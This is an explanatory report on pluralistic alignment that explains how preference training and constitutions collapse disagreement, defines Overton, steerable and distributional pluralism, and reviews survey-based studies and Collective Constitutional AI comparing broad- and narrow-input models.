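# Measuring whether AI models trained on broad public input represent disagreement better

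## Three ways a model can represent disagreement

A large language model first learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Its developers then train it to behave as an assistant, and much of this training relies on human judgment. People compare the model's responses and choose the better one, or they write principles that responses should follow. They often disagree about both the choices and the principles, but ordinary training tends to settle on a single preferred response. Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to make a model's behaviour reflect such disagreement.

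One proposal is to collect the judgments used in training from a wider range of people. A broad-input model is trained on ratings or rules gathered from a diverse or representative group. A narrow-input model is trained on input from the developer or from a small or uniform rater pool (the people whose judgments go into training). Comparing them requires a score that shows whether a broad-input model represents disagreement better than an otherwise identical narrow-input model. Knowing who supplied the ratings may not be enough, because the mechanics of training give some reason to doubt that ratings from more kinds of people always produce a model that reflects more kinds of people.

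### How a model learns from ratings

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow instructions; they collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them; then they optimise the language model against that reward model. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the formula that developers commonly use to fit it, known as Bradley-Terry. The chance that a rater prefers response a to response b depends only on the two rewards:

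P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If the two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning, and if a's reward is one point higher, a wins about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts r until these predicted chances match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version.

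Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. They showed that a reward can be rewritten as a measure of how much more likely the language model is to produce a response than a frozen copy of the starting model is. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons. Each comparison raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. The underlying formula and objective stay the same. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that every training objective of this kind amounts to a rule for making collective decisions.

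In this formula, the reward depends on the prompt and the response but not on the rater, so two raters who would give opposite verdicts contribute to the same number. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists aggregation as a separate step in which developers merge several raters' verdicts on the same responses, for instance by majority, before training the reward model. This assumes that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) explains.

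Early methods recorded little disagreement to aggregate. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on its InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and chose them partly for their agreement with the researchers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so for most items no one could tell from the data whether the choice was contested. The researchers acknowledged this and said they were not claiming that their contractors were the right source of preferences.

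When several people do rate the same pair of responses, they often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, published the individual labels for two datasets that had previously included only merged labels. Raters diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Much of this disagreement had little to do with values. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Little of the disagreement was simple error, yet the reward models they trained barely reflected it in their scores. One model, trained on merged HelpSteer2 labels, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the winner, and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every individual label did not solve this.

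Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens to mixed opinions inside a single reward. They proved that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule, in which an option's score is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another option. (The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random, so real training only approximates it.)

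For example, suppose a town is asked whether a secondary school should ban pupils' phones. 50% of people want a ban for the whole school day, 30% would allow phones at breaks, and 20% want no rule. The first and last groups both rank phones at breaks second, and the middle group prefers no rule to a full ban. Phones at breaks then beats the ban in 50% of comparisons and beats no rule in 80%, an average of 65%. The ban averages 50% and no rule 35%. The reward model therefore ranks phones at breaks highest, although it is the first choice of only 30% of people, and optimisation pushes the language model towards it.

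A different rater pool changes the percentages in this sum. If everyone in a narrow pool favoured a ban, the ban would win, and switching to a representative pool would change the winner to phones at breaks. That is arguably an improvement, but there is still only one winner, and the answer favoured by the 20% comes last either way. The penalty for drifting leaves some variety in the trained model's responses, but the amount depends on the starting model and the reward gaps, and has no particular connection with the town's split of 50, 30 and 20%.

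Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how this could do harm. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to offer less of that information, which slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant. A more representative pool of raters might help, but only if it changed the average enough. Coyne calls it self-defeating to pick raters for the range of harms they can recognise and then average their judgments, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also warns that training designed around diversity can still end up selecting a single target.

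### Training from a constitution

In this field, a constitution is a written list of principles used to train a model's behaviour. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues introduced training with a constitution at the AI company Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022), to train a harmless assistant without human ratings of harm.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. They had it criticise each response according to a principle drawn at random from the constitution, then rewrite the response. They repeated this several times per prompt and trained a new model on the final versions. The new model then produced pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and a language model picked the better of each pair according to a principle, as if answering a multiple-choice question. The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF. The researchers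 combined the language model's choices with human ratings of helpfulness, fitted a preference model (another name for a reward model) to them, and optimised against it.

The constitution replaces many thousands of human verdicts with about a page of text. The researchers used about ten principles, which they say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and they thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. Disagreement can be lost when the writers settle on the wording, and again when the model applies a principle, because it returns one verdict per pair, based on the meanings of words like "harmful" it learned from its original training text. Coyne observes that a constitution written by the designers carries their preferences, while its application draws on that training text. If an outside body chooses the principles, the same method extends that body's judgments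 instead.

Unlike pairwise ratings, a constitution can include an explicit instruction to give several views on contested questions, and training will then reward the model for giving them. However, the public might not include such an instruction.

The method has changed since 2022. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it hopes for. Its Claude models use the document to produce synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic consulted outside experts while writing the document, but the text is still its own, so these models count as narrow-input in the comparison.

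### The three definitions

If training can turn a broad rater pool into one preferred answer, knowing who was consulted doesn't tell us whether the model represents their disagreement. We have to test the model, and the test needs a definition of success. The field has largely taken its definitions from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's notation, M is the model, x is a query and y is a response.

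Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public treats as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to a query covers all the reasonable answers. Formally, if R is the set of reasonable query-answer pairs, the window for a query x is W(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}, and the model's response M(x) must equal W(x). They mainly had advice-giving in mind, where a confident, one-sided answer can sway the user's judgment.

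The window depends on who decides which answers are reasonable, as the paper acknowledges. Expert panels are hard to scale up. A poll needs a cut-off. At 15% support, all three answers about school phones belong in the window, but at 25% the no-rule answer is excluded and a response that omits it passes. A badly drawn window also produces false balance by presenting a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. The paper suggests stating how much support each view has, though it notes that the models of the time did this poorly.

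Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to reflect a particular view when asked. Let A be a set of attributes, which may be values, schools of thought or groups of people. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, given a query x and an attribute a from A, its response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a. This is mostly meant for customisation, such as writing assistance, creative work, or support that follows particular therapeutic values. Somebody has to decide which attributes the model should accept (hate speech is the obvious exclusion), and that choice can be criticised as arbitrary, as can the choice of what counts as reasonable. Broad attributes also invite stereotypes, as in "Answer as a Catholic would", because Catholics disagree with each other.

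A model has distributional pluralism if it is as likely to give each answer to a prompt as the people in a stated population are. Researchers can compare the model's distribution of answers with the population's using a measure such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when the two are identical. Sorensen and colleagues list mainly research uses: simulating a population, piloting a survey, or studying the internet as a record of culture. They ask who the target population of a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT would be, but do not answer the question. They also concede that a model that copies popular opinion will copy harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

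Rafailov and colleagues give what is probably the best short argument against using distributional pluralism as a general standard. They point out that a model should be able to describe a misconception that half of all people hold, but nobody wants it to assert that misconception in half of its answers. The argument seems decisive for questions of fact and less clearly so for questions of value, though people who ask an assistant for advice are seldom asking for an opinion picked at random from the electorate.

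### One question, three tests

The three definitions require different things of a model, although they can sound alike. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), contrasts them using a hypothetical question about car-free streets on which opinion splits 50, 30 and 20. The school-phone question has the same split, and it is easy to describe three models that each satisfy a different definition and fail the other two.

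| Model | Asked the plain question ten times | Asked to speak for someone who wants no rule | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing model | Sets out all three answers every time | Sets out all three answers again | Overton only |
| Role-playing model | Recommends the ban every time | Argues for no rule (and likewise for the other views on request) | Steerable only |
| Sampling model | Recommends one answer at a time: the ban in about five responses, breaks in three, no rule in two | The same mixture as before | Distributional only |

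The listing model fails the distributional test because each townsperson would give one of the three answers, not an overview of them. The role-playing model can voice any view, but a user who does not know to ask will see only the ban. A user who asks the sampling model once gets one opinion and no hint that others exist. Even after ten tries, there is about an 11% chance that the no-rule answer has not appeared. Sorensen and colleagues allow either a single response or a set of responses to count as Overton-pluralistic, so someone who pooled many samples could argue that the sampling model qualifies. Hardly anyone uses an assistant that way, so it makes sense to judge single responses.

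Only Overton and distributional pluralism conflict directly, because both concern the same unsteered prompt. One response cannot both list every view and give a single view drawn in proportion to its share of the population. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the two may be at odds. Steerable pluralism involves a different input, the pair (x, a), so the definitions allow a model to list the views by default and argue for one of them on request. Training can still bring Overton and steerable pluralism into conflict if heavy rewards for balance produce a model that keeps balancing views when a user wants one side.

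Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 short contested questions to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 before and after alignment training, drawing five responses to each. GPT-4, acting as an LLM judge (a language model that scores responses in place of human raters), sorted the responses into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most responses took a side before alignment training, while most gave both sides afterwards, consistently from one sample to the next. The researchers interpreted this as a loss of distributional pluralism and a gain in Overton pluralism. The gain is better supported than the loss, because they measured variety across samples but had no data on the shares of people who would give each answer. Counting "both" as Overton pluralism is also generous when a question has more than two sides.

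Ordinary alignment training produced the balanced responses in their result, which complicates the comparison between broad and narrow input. The Borda rule suggests one way this could happen. If the school-phone example included another response that laid out all three answers, and everyone ranked it second, just behind their own favourite, it would win with an average of about 67%, ahead of phones at breaks at 53%. Sorensen and colleagues note more generally that RLHF may lead to Overton pluralism to the extent that raters like it. A small, uniform rater pool that likes balanced responses could therefore yield a model that does well on coverage, the share of distinct human viewpoints on a question that a response represents. A high coverage score for a broad-input model is therefore weak evidence that broad input helped, unless an otherwise identical model trained on narrow input has also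 been scored.

More varied output is a different property from all three. A model that gives each of the three answers about school phones a third of the time is as varied as it can be with those answers, but it overstates the smallest group by 13 percentage points. A model can also phrase the case for a ban in ten different ways and still cover only one view, or add a fourth answer that nobody in the town holds. Similarly, Lake and colleagues found that some of the variety in the untrained Llama 2 came from irrelevant or useless text, including a stray block of computer data. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that a narrow spread of answers is right where the population largely agrees. Variety is easy to measure, which perhaps explains its appeal, but measuring it doesn't involve comparing the model's answers with what people think.

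### Whose disagreement counts

Wu and Bodhwani's main contribution is to separate two questions that papers on pluralism tend to run together. One concerns the kind of behaviour under test, for which they keep the three definitions. The other concerns the reference population, the people whose views or ratings define success. It may be a whole population taken together, a country or region that the researchers compare with others, or a subgroup defined by something like age or religion. For distributional pluralism they write the target as

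P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where M stands for the model, H for the humans and g for the chosen reference. Change g and the same responses can go from success to failure. The sampling model matches the town as a whole. If 80% of the pupils want no rule, it misses them badly.

A model can match the overall distribution of answers in a population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% of people say yes, and in the other 20% do. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts 50% overall and gets a perfect aggregate score, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. The case is hypothetical, and they don't claim to have found a model that behaves this way. The possibility matters for broad input because people usually recruit a wide pool of raters out of concern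 for groups that an average conceals.

The reference population is also distinct from the rater pool. Developers might train on ratings from one country and test against opinion in another, or train on a representative sample and then measure success by the preferences of paying customers. The appropriate reference depends partly on why developers consulted the raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a representative pool serves no purpose. They may supply evidence of what a community thinks. The community is then the natural reference population, and the trained model should preserve its percentages, because the ratings are meant to estimate the spread of opinion. Or raters may hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature drawn at random, whose majority decisions can bind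 those who voted the other way. On this last view, a broad-input model could be more legitimate than a narrow-input one even if it scored no higher on any form of pluralism. Its legitimacy would be a good reason to prefer it, but would not show that it represents disagreement better.

A usable score has to specify both the behaviour and the reference population. Of the 70 works up to mid-October 2026 that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 specified both clearly enough to classify. Some of the 29 covered more than one combination of behaviour and population, which gave 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism. All four Overton entries used a whole population as the reference, so by the review's criteria no study had yet tested whether a model's responses cover the views that people in a particular country or subgroup regard as reasonable.

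## Matching survey answers before and after alignment training

An opinion poll records what share of a stated population chose each answer, so it gives researchers a ready-made reference for distributional pluralism. They ask a model the poll's questions and measure how far its answers are from the public's. Most of the evidence that alignment training makes models less representative comes from such studies. Almost all of them compare models with and without alignment training, rather than models trained with different rater pools, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of broad input.

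### From a poll to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of thousands of Americans from 60 demographic groups. The researchers showed a model each question with its lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next piece of text. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinion. They left the option to refuse out of this distribution and compared refusals separately.

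The options in these polls usually run in order, for instance from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone chose "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" would be less wrong than one that answered "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues wanted a distance that reflects this, so they chose Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other. Moving all the probability by one option gives a distance of 1, so with N options the distance cannot exceed N − 1. They score each question as 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the distance. A model's representativeness is its average score over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

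*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, introduces GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions for comparing a model's answers with those of people in different countries. Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs across countries. The paper compares the model with one country at a time. Its similarity score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between their answer distributions, averaged over questions.

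Total variation is the simplest of the usual distances. If P(y) is the share of the population that gives answer y, and Q(y) is the model's probability of giving it, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

This is the amount of probability that would have to move for the two distributions to match. Jensen-Shannon distance instead compares each distribution with their midpoint, C(y) = ½(P(y) + Q(y)):

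JSD(P, Q) = √[ ½ Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/C(y)) + ½ Σ Q(y) log₂(Q(y)/C(y)) ]

An answer with zero probability adds nothing to its own sum. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

The example of the town that disagrees about school phones shows how the measures differ. One model in the table leans towards a ban and never gives the no-rule answer. The other leans towards allowing phones at breaks but still gives all three answers.

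| | Full ban | Phones at breaks | No rule | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 50% | 30% | 20% | | | |
| Ban-leaning model | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Breaks-leaning model | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

For the ban-leaning model, total variation is half of 0.2 + 0 + 0.2, or 0.2. For Jensen-Shannon distance, the midpoint distribution is 60, 30 and 10%, the two sums are 0.068 and 0.156, and the square root of their average is 0.33. Total variation is the same for both models. Jensen-Shannon distance is higher for the ban-leaning model because it drops an answer, and Wasserstein distance is higher because the missing 20% has moved two places along the scale. The OpinionQA formula would give the ban-leaning model 0.80 and the GlobalOpinionQA formula would give it 0.67, so scores from the two datasets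 are not comparable. With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance would be 0.28 instead of 0.33, and Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which base they used.

### The early results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. Each of the 60 demographic groups gave answers closer to those of the overall US public than any model did. Training on human feedback seemed to make OpenAI's models less representative. The score for similarity to political moderates' answers was 0.792 for the base model davinci, which was trained only to predict text, and 0.705 for the later text-davinci-003. AI21's tuned model scored about the same as its base models. The companies had not fully described their models, so the researchers could not be sure that every "base" model was one.

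The fairly clear reason for text-davinci-003's low score was that it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people disagreed. Durmus and colleagues found the same concentration in an Anthropic model. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer. This model's raters were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, so a fairly representative national pool did not prevent the concentration. A narrower pool might have produced a worse result, but nobody trained an otherwise identical model on one. Researchers later used OpinionQA to compare a publicly written constitution with one from Anthropic.

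Sorensen and colleagues then ran a more systematic comparison of base models and their aligned versions. They compared the models' answers to GlobalOpinionQA questions with those of people in the US, Japan and Germany, and their answers to a 120-question personality test with those of a global population. The figures below are Jensen-Shannon distances, averaged over five wordings of the prompt. A higher figure means the model's answers are less like the population's.

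| Base model | US answers, before and after | Personality test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, aligned as Alpaca | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA, aligned as Tulu | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| LLaMA 2 (7B) | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Every model's distance from Japanese and German answers also rose. The researchers estimated the distance between the American and Japanese publics at 0.26, so even the base models were further from Americans than the Japanese are.

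GPT-3 on the personality test is the one exception. Sorensen and colleagues urge caution about this result because OpenAI no longer offered the original models, and they could not confirm that OpenAI had made their "after" model from their "before" model. The same doubt applies to GPT-3's small rises on the survey questions. LLaMA is more informative. Its two aligned versions share a base model but differ by 0.11 on US answers, so the training recipe evidently matters a lot. But recipes differ in data, methods and raters, and a before-and-after figure can't show how much of the change came from the raters.

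### Three ways to get an answer

One weakness of these early scores, unrelated to training, is that a model can express a distribution of opinion in several ways. It can assign probabilities to the option letters, answer repeatedly so that researchers can count the answers, or state percentages directly. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared such methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, using questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey about books. They asked each model to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats or women.

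GPT-4's average total variation was 0.550 when the researchers read its letter probabilities, 0.278 when they asked for a string of 30 sample answers, and 0.229 when they asked for percentages. Giving every option an equal chance would have scored 0.363, so the model did much worse than guessing by the first method and clearly better by the other two. The researchers also told models the odds of a biased coin and asked for a flip. The letter probabilities were badly off even though the prompt contained the right answer, while a sequence of 30 flips or a stated percentage came much closer. Apparently a model can describe a distribution even when its letter probabilities don't match it.

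This matters for the before-and-after result because alignment training changes some of these abilities more than others. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three newer pairs of base and post-trained models (post-training is everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text) on 59 Pew questions about economic issues. In one task, the model answered each question 100 times in its own words as an interview participant, and an LLM judge matched each response to a poll option. In the other, the model estimated the percentages directly. The table gives total variation, averaged over the general public and six groups. Giving every option an equal chance would score 0.271.

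| Model | Sampled answers: base | Sampled answers: post-trained | Stated percentages: base | Stated percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The loss that Sorensen and colleagues reported therefore reappears in newer models, and in free text, where the order of the options can't distort the answers. Sampling the post-trained models more randomly did not fix it. When the models stated percentages, though, post-training helped two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stated percentages, had the best score, 0.142.

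The comparison is imperfect because the prompts differed. The base models were given an interview transcript to continue, while the post-trained models were instructed to simulate a participant. The judge also agreed with a human annotator on only 74% of responses. The base models matched the public better than the post-trained ones did, but still not closely. By total variation, they beat a baseline that gives every option equal probability in only 11 of 21 comparisons. By Wasserstein distance, they beat it in 20 of 21, which suggests that their errors mostly fell on neighbouring options.

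*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including surveys, moral dilemmas and economic games. It used a score on which 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every answer an equal chance. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 and the best base model 15.9, which seems to contradict the findings above. But *SimBench* read the probabilities of answer letters from base models and asked tuned models for percentages, because this worked best for each kind. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between producing opinions and describing them. More usefully, *SimBench* found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are divided. The method is unlikely to explain the worsening, since asking for percentages, if anything, favors tuned models.

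Sampled answers match the definition of distributional pluralism most closely. A model that can accurately report that 20% of the town wants no rule about phones, but recommends the ban every time, is useful but lacks distributional pluralism. Training on broader ratings could conceivably improve a model's stated percentages without improving its sampled answers, or the reverse, so a study that reported only stated percentages might credit broad input with a change that users see only if they ask for the percentages.

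### Where the spread is lost

Knowing whether ratings caused the loss of disagreement would help in judging whether broader ratings could restore it. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) has the best evidence on this because it followed one model through each stage of its training. Ziaei started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then tested the successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model built on it. Each version answered World Values Survey questions as real respondents from 12 countries, based on short descriptions of their age, religion and values. The main measure was the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the humans' answers, so a value of 1 means the two are equally spread out.

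| Stage of training | Spread relative to humans | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After supervised instruction tuning | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Almost all of the loss of spread came in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training, which uses comparisons between responses, restored a little of it. This casts doubt on the idea that a wider rater pool would fix the problem, because the raters' comparisons were used only after most of the spread had gone. A broader group might also have to write or choose the example responses.

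That inference is based on one training pipeline and six test questions. The base model's answers were also too spread out, so part of the drop in spread was a correction. The drop is statistically secure, but the uncertainty ranges for the Wasserstein distances overlap. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same base model kept more of the spread (0.71) and had a Wasserstein distance of 0.60, which again suggests that the training method matters.

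Ziaei also tested commercial models. Relative spread was 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.60 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.87 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was still the furthest of the three from the human answers, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.89, so the variation in its answers did not match the variation in people's. These figures do not compare models before and after alignment training. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that developers do not release the base versions of their leading models, and it remains unknown whether the pattern holds at that scale.

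Ziaei also tested something close to broad input by training a version of Tulu 3 on 100,000 survey answers from people in all 12 countries. On questions the model had not seen, its accuracy at predicting individual answers rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, and its Wasserstein distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55. However, its relative spread also fell, from 0.64 to 0.50, as the model moved towards the most common answer for each kind of person. Sampling with more randomness barely helped, since it changed under 4% of the answers. This is an imperfect test because survey answers aren't ratings of responses, but it shows that training data from many countries can bring a model closer to people on average while further narrowing the range of its answers.

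### Whether the views moved into longer responses

Lake and colleagues interpret the loss of variety more optimistically, based on Llama 2's shift from one-sided to two-sided responses. They suggest that views that used to appear in separate responses now appear together in one, so little of value was lost.

A model could score worse than its base version on every distance in this section and still give an ordinary user more information about the disagreement. A multiple-choice question doesn't allow a response that sets out three positions, so a model that would normally give one has to pick a letter. The interview task has a similar effect because the model has to speak as one person.

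Lake and colleagues tested the harder part of the claim, that nothing useful was lost, by taking 50 open-ended questions and comparing each response from the aligned Llama 2 with five from the base model. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base response was and how fully the aligned response covered its content. When the aligned response left a lot out, the base response was usually unhelpful. Length is a large part of the explanation. On the short contested questions, the aligned model's responses averaged 412 words and the base model's 37, so the aligned model had far more room for a second or third view.

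This only partly supports the claim. A view that the base model gives 10% of the time has a 59% chance of not appearing in five samples, so the test would often miss the disappearance of a rare view. GPT-4 is itself an aligned model, and it might rate a response as unhelpful for the same reasons that alignment training suppressed it. Most importantly, the benchmark was the base model's output, not a human population. If many people hold an opinion that neither version of Llama 2 ever expresses, the test doesn't count that opinion as lost.

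Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) give some evidence in *Narrowing the Horizon* that the losses are selective. They asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best or most promising response to the climate crisis, using 64 wordings and 50 samples of each, and counted the topics that came up. Renewable energy became far more common after post-training. Its odds of appearing in the larger post-trained models were about 45 times those in the smaller base models. Alternative economic systems and social or political approaches became rarer. In answers about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common and reform of landlordship became rarer. Post-training therefore reduced some recognisable political opinion as well as the noise that Lake and colleagues had found.

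However, the prompts asked for one-sentence answers, which excludes the long, many-sided responses that Lake and colleagues' argument depends on. The two findings are compatible, because alignment training may favour certain ideas when there is room for only one and still produce a wider survey of opinion when there is room for several. To find out whether the longer responses include the views people actually hold, researchers have to start from those views, which neither study did.

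### What an average can hide

A good survey score can also hide large errors. If a model swaps the opinions of Wu and Bodhwani's two groups (80% and 20% in favour), its total variation from the population is 0, but from each group it is 0.6. Errors can cancel in this way only when researchers ask the model to answer as a member of each group. Without a group label, the model has a single distribution. If that distribution matches the population at 50%, it is 0.3 away from each group, and no amount of training could make it fit both.

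Real models also misjudge the differences between groups, though less neatly. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the differences among six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, in human data and in models' sampled answers. Base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them, which looks like stereotyping. In Ziaei's study, the version of Tulu 3 trained on survey answers kept half of the spread in human answers overall. It kept 70% to 87% of the spread within the rich Western countries but only 11% within Nigeria, even though its training data included answers from Nigerians.

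A model can also drop a minority answer with little effect on these measures. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup that splits 70, 20 and 10% over three answers, and a model that gives them 70, 30 and 0%. One person in ten holds an opinion that the model never expresses, yet total variation is only 0.1. Jensen-Shannon distance is more sensitive to missing answers and comes to 0.24, but that is still lower than any distance Sorensen and colleagues measured on US opinion, before or after alignment, so this model would look unusually representative by the field's standards.

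A test of broad input could easily miss an improvement here. If a wider rater pool restored the missing 10% and changed nothing else, total variation would improve by at most a tenth of a point, and a few such gains would barely change the average on a survey of a thousand questions. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting missing answers separately for each group, with the uncertainty from small samples.

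## Rules written with public input: Collective Constitutional AI and OpenAI's survey

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, came much closer than the before-and-after survey studies to isolating the effect of who supplied the input. They trained one model on a constitution drawn from the suggestions and votes of about a thousand Americans and another on Anthropic's own constitution, with otherwise identical training. Anthropic ran the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI, and first published the results in a blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). In 2025 OpenAI consulted a similar number of people in 19 countries about its own rules, but it did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without their input.

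Both projects mainly asked people how an AI system should behave, not what they think about taxes or immigration. People who disagree about immigration may still agree on how a chatbot should discuss it, so it is hard to know whether an opinion poll fairly tests the resulting model.

### From 1,002 people to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching on race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already paying some attention to AI in 2023 better than it represents the rest of the public.

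Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They normally had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. The researchers started the process with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution cannot fulfil, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements.

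Polis groups people by how they vote, without using their demographics. It places them on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar voting records are close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

They then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the levels of agreement in the groups:

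GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), taken over every group g

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with statement s. The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everyone agrees. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

The formula penalises uneven support. If the larger group is the one with 90% support, the rejected statement has 86.5% support overall. A statement with 86% support in the larger group and 85% in the smaller one scores 0.731 and is accepted, although its overall support is slightly lower, at 85.6%. A statement that everyone in one group supports still needs 72.3% support in the other, however small that group is. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree".

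Huang and colleagues set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They did this partly because they thought training was more likely to work on a constitution of similar length. The median statement scored 0.70, so at least half of the statements missed the cut-off.

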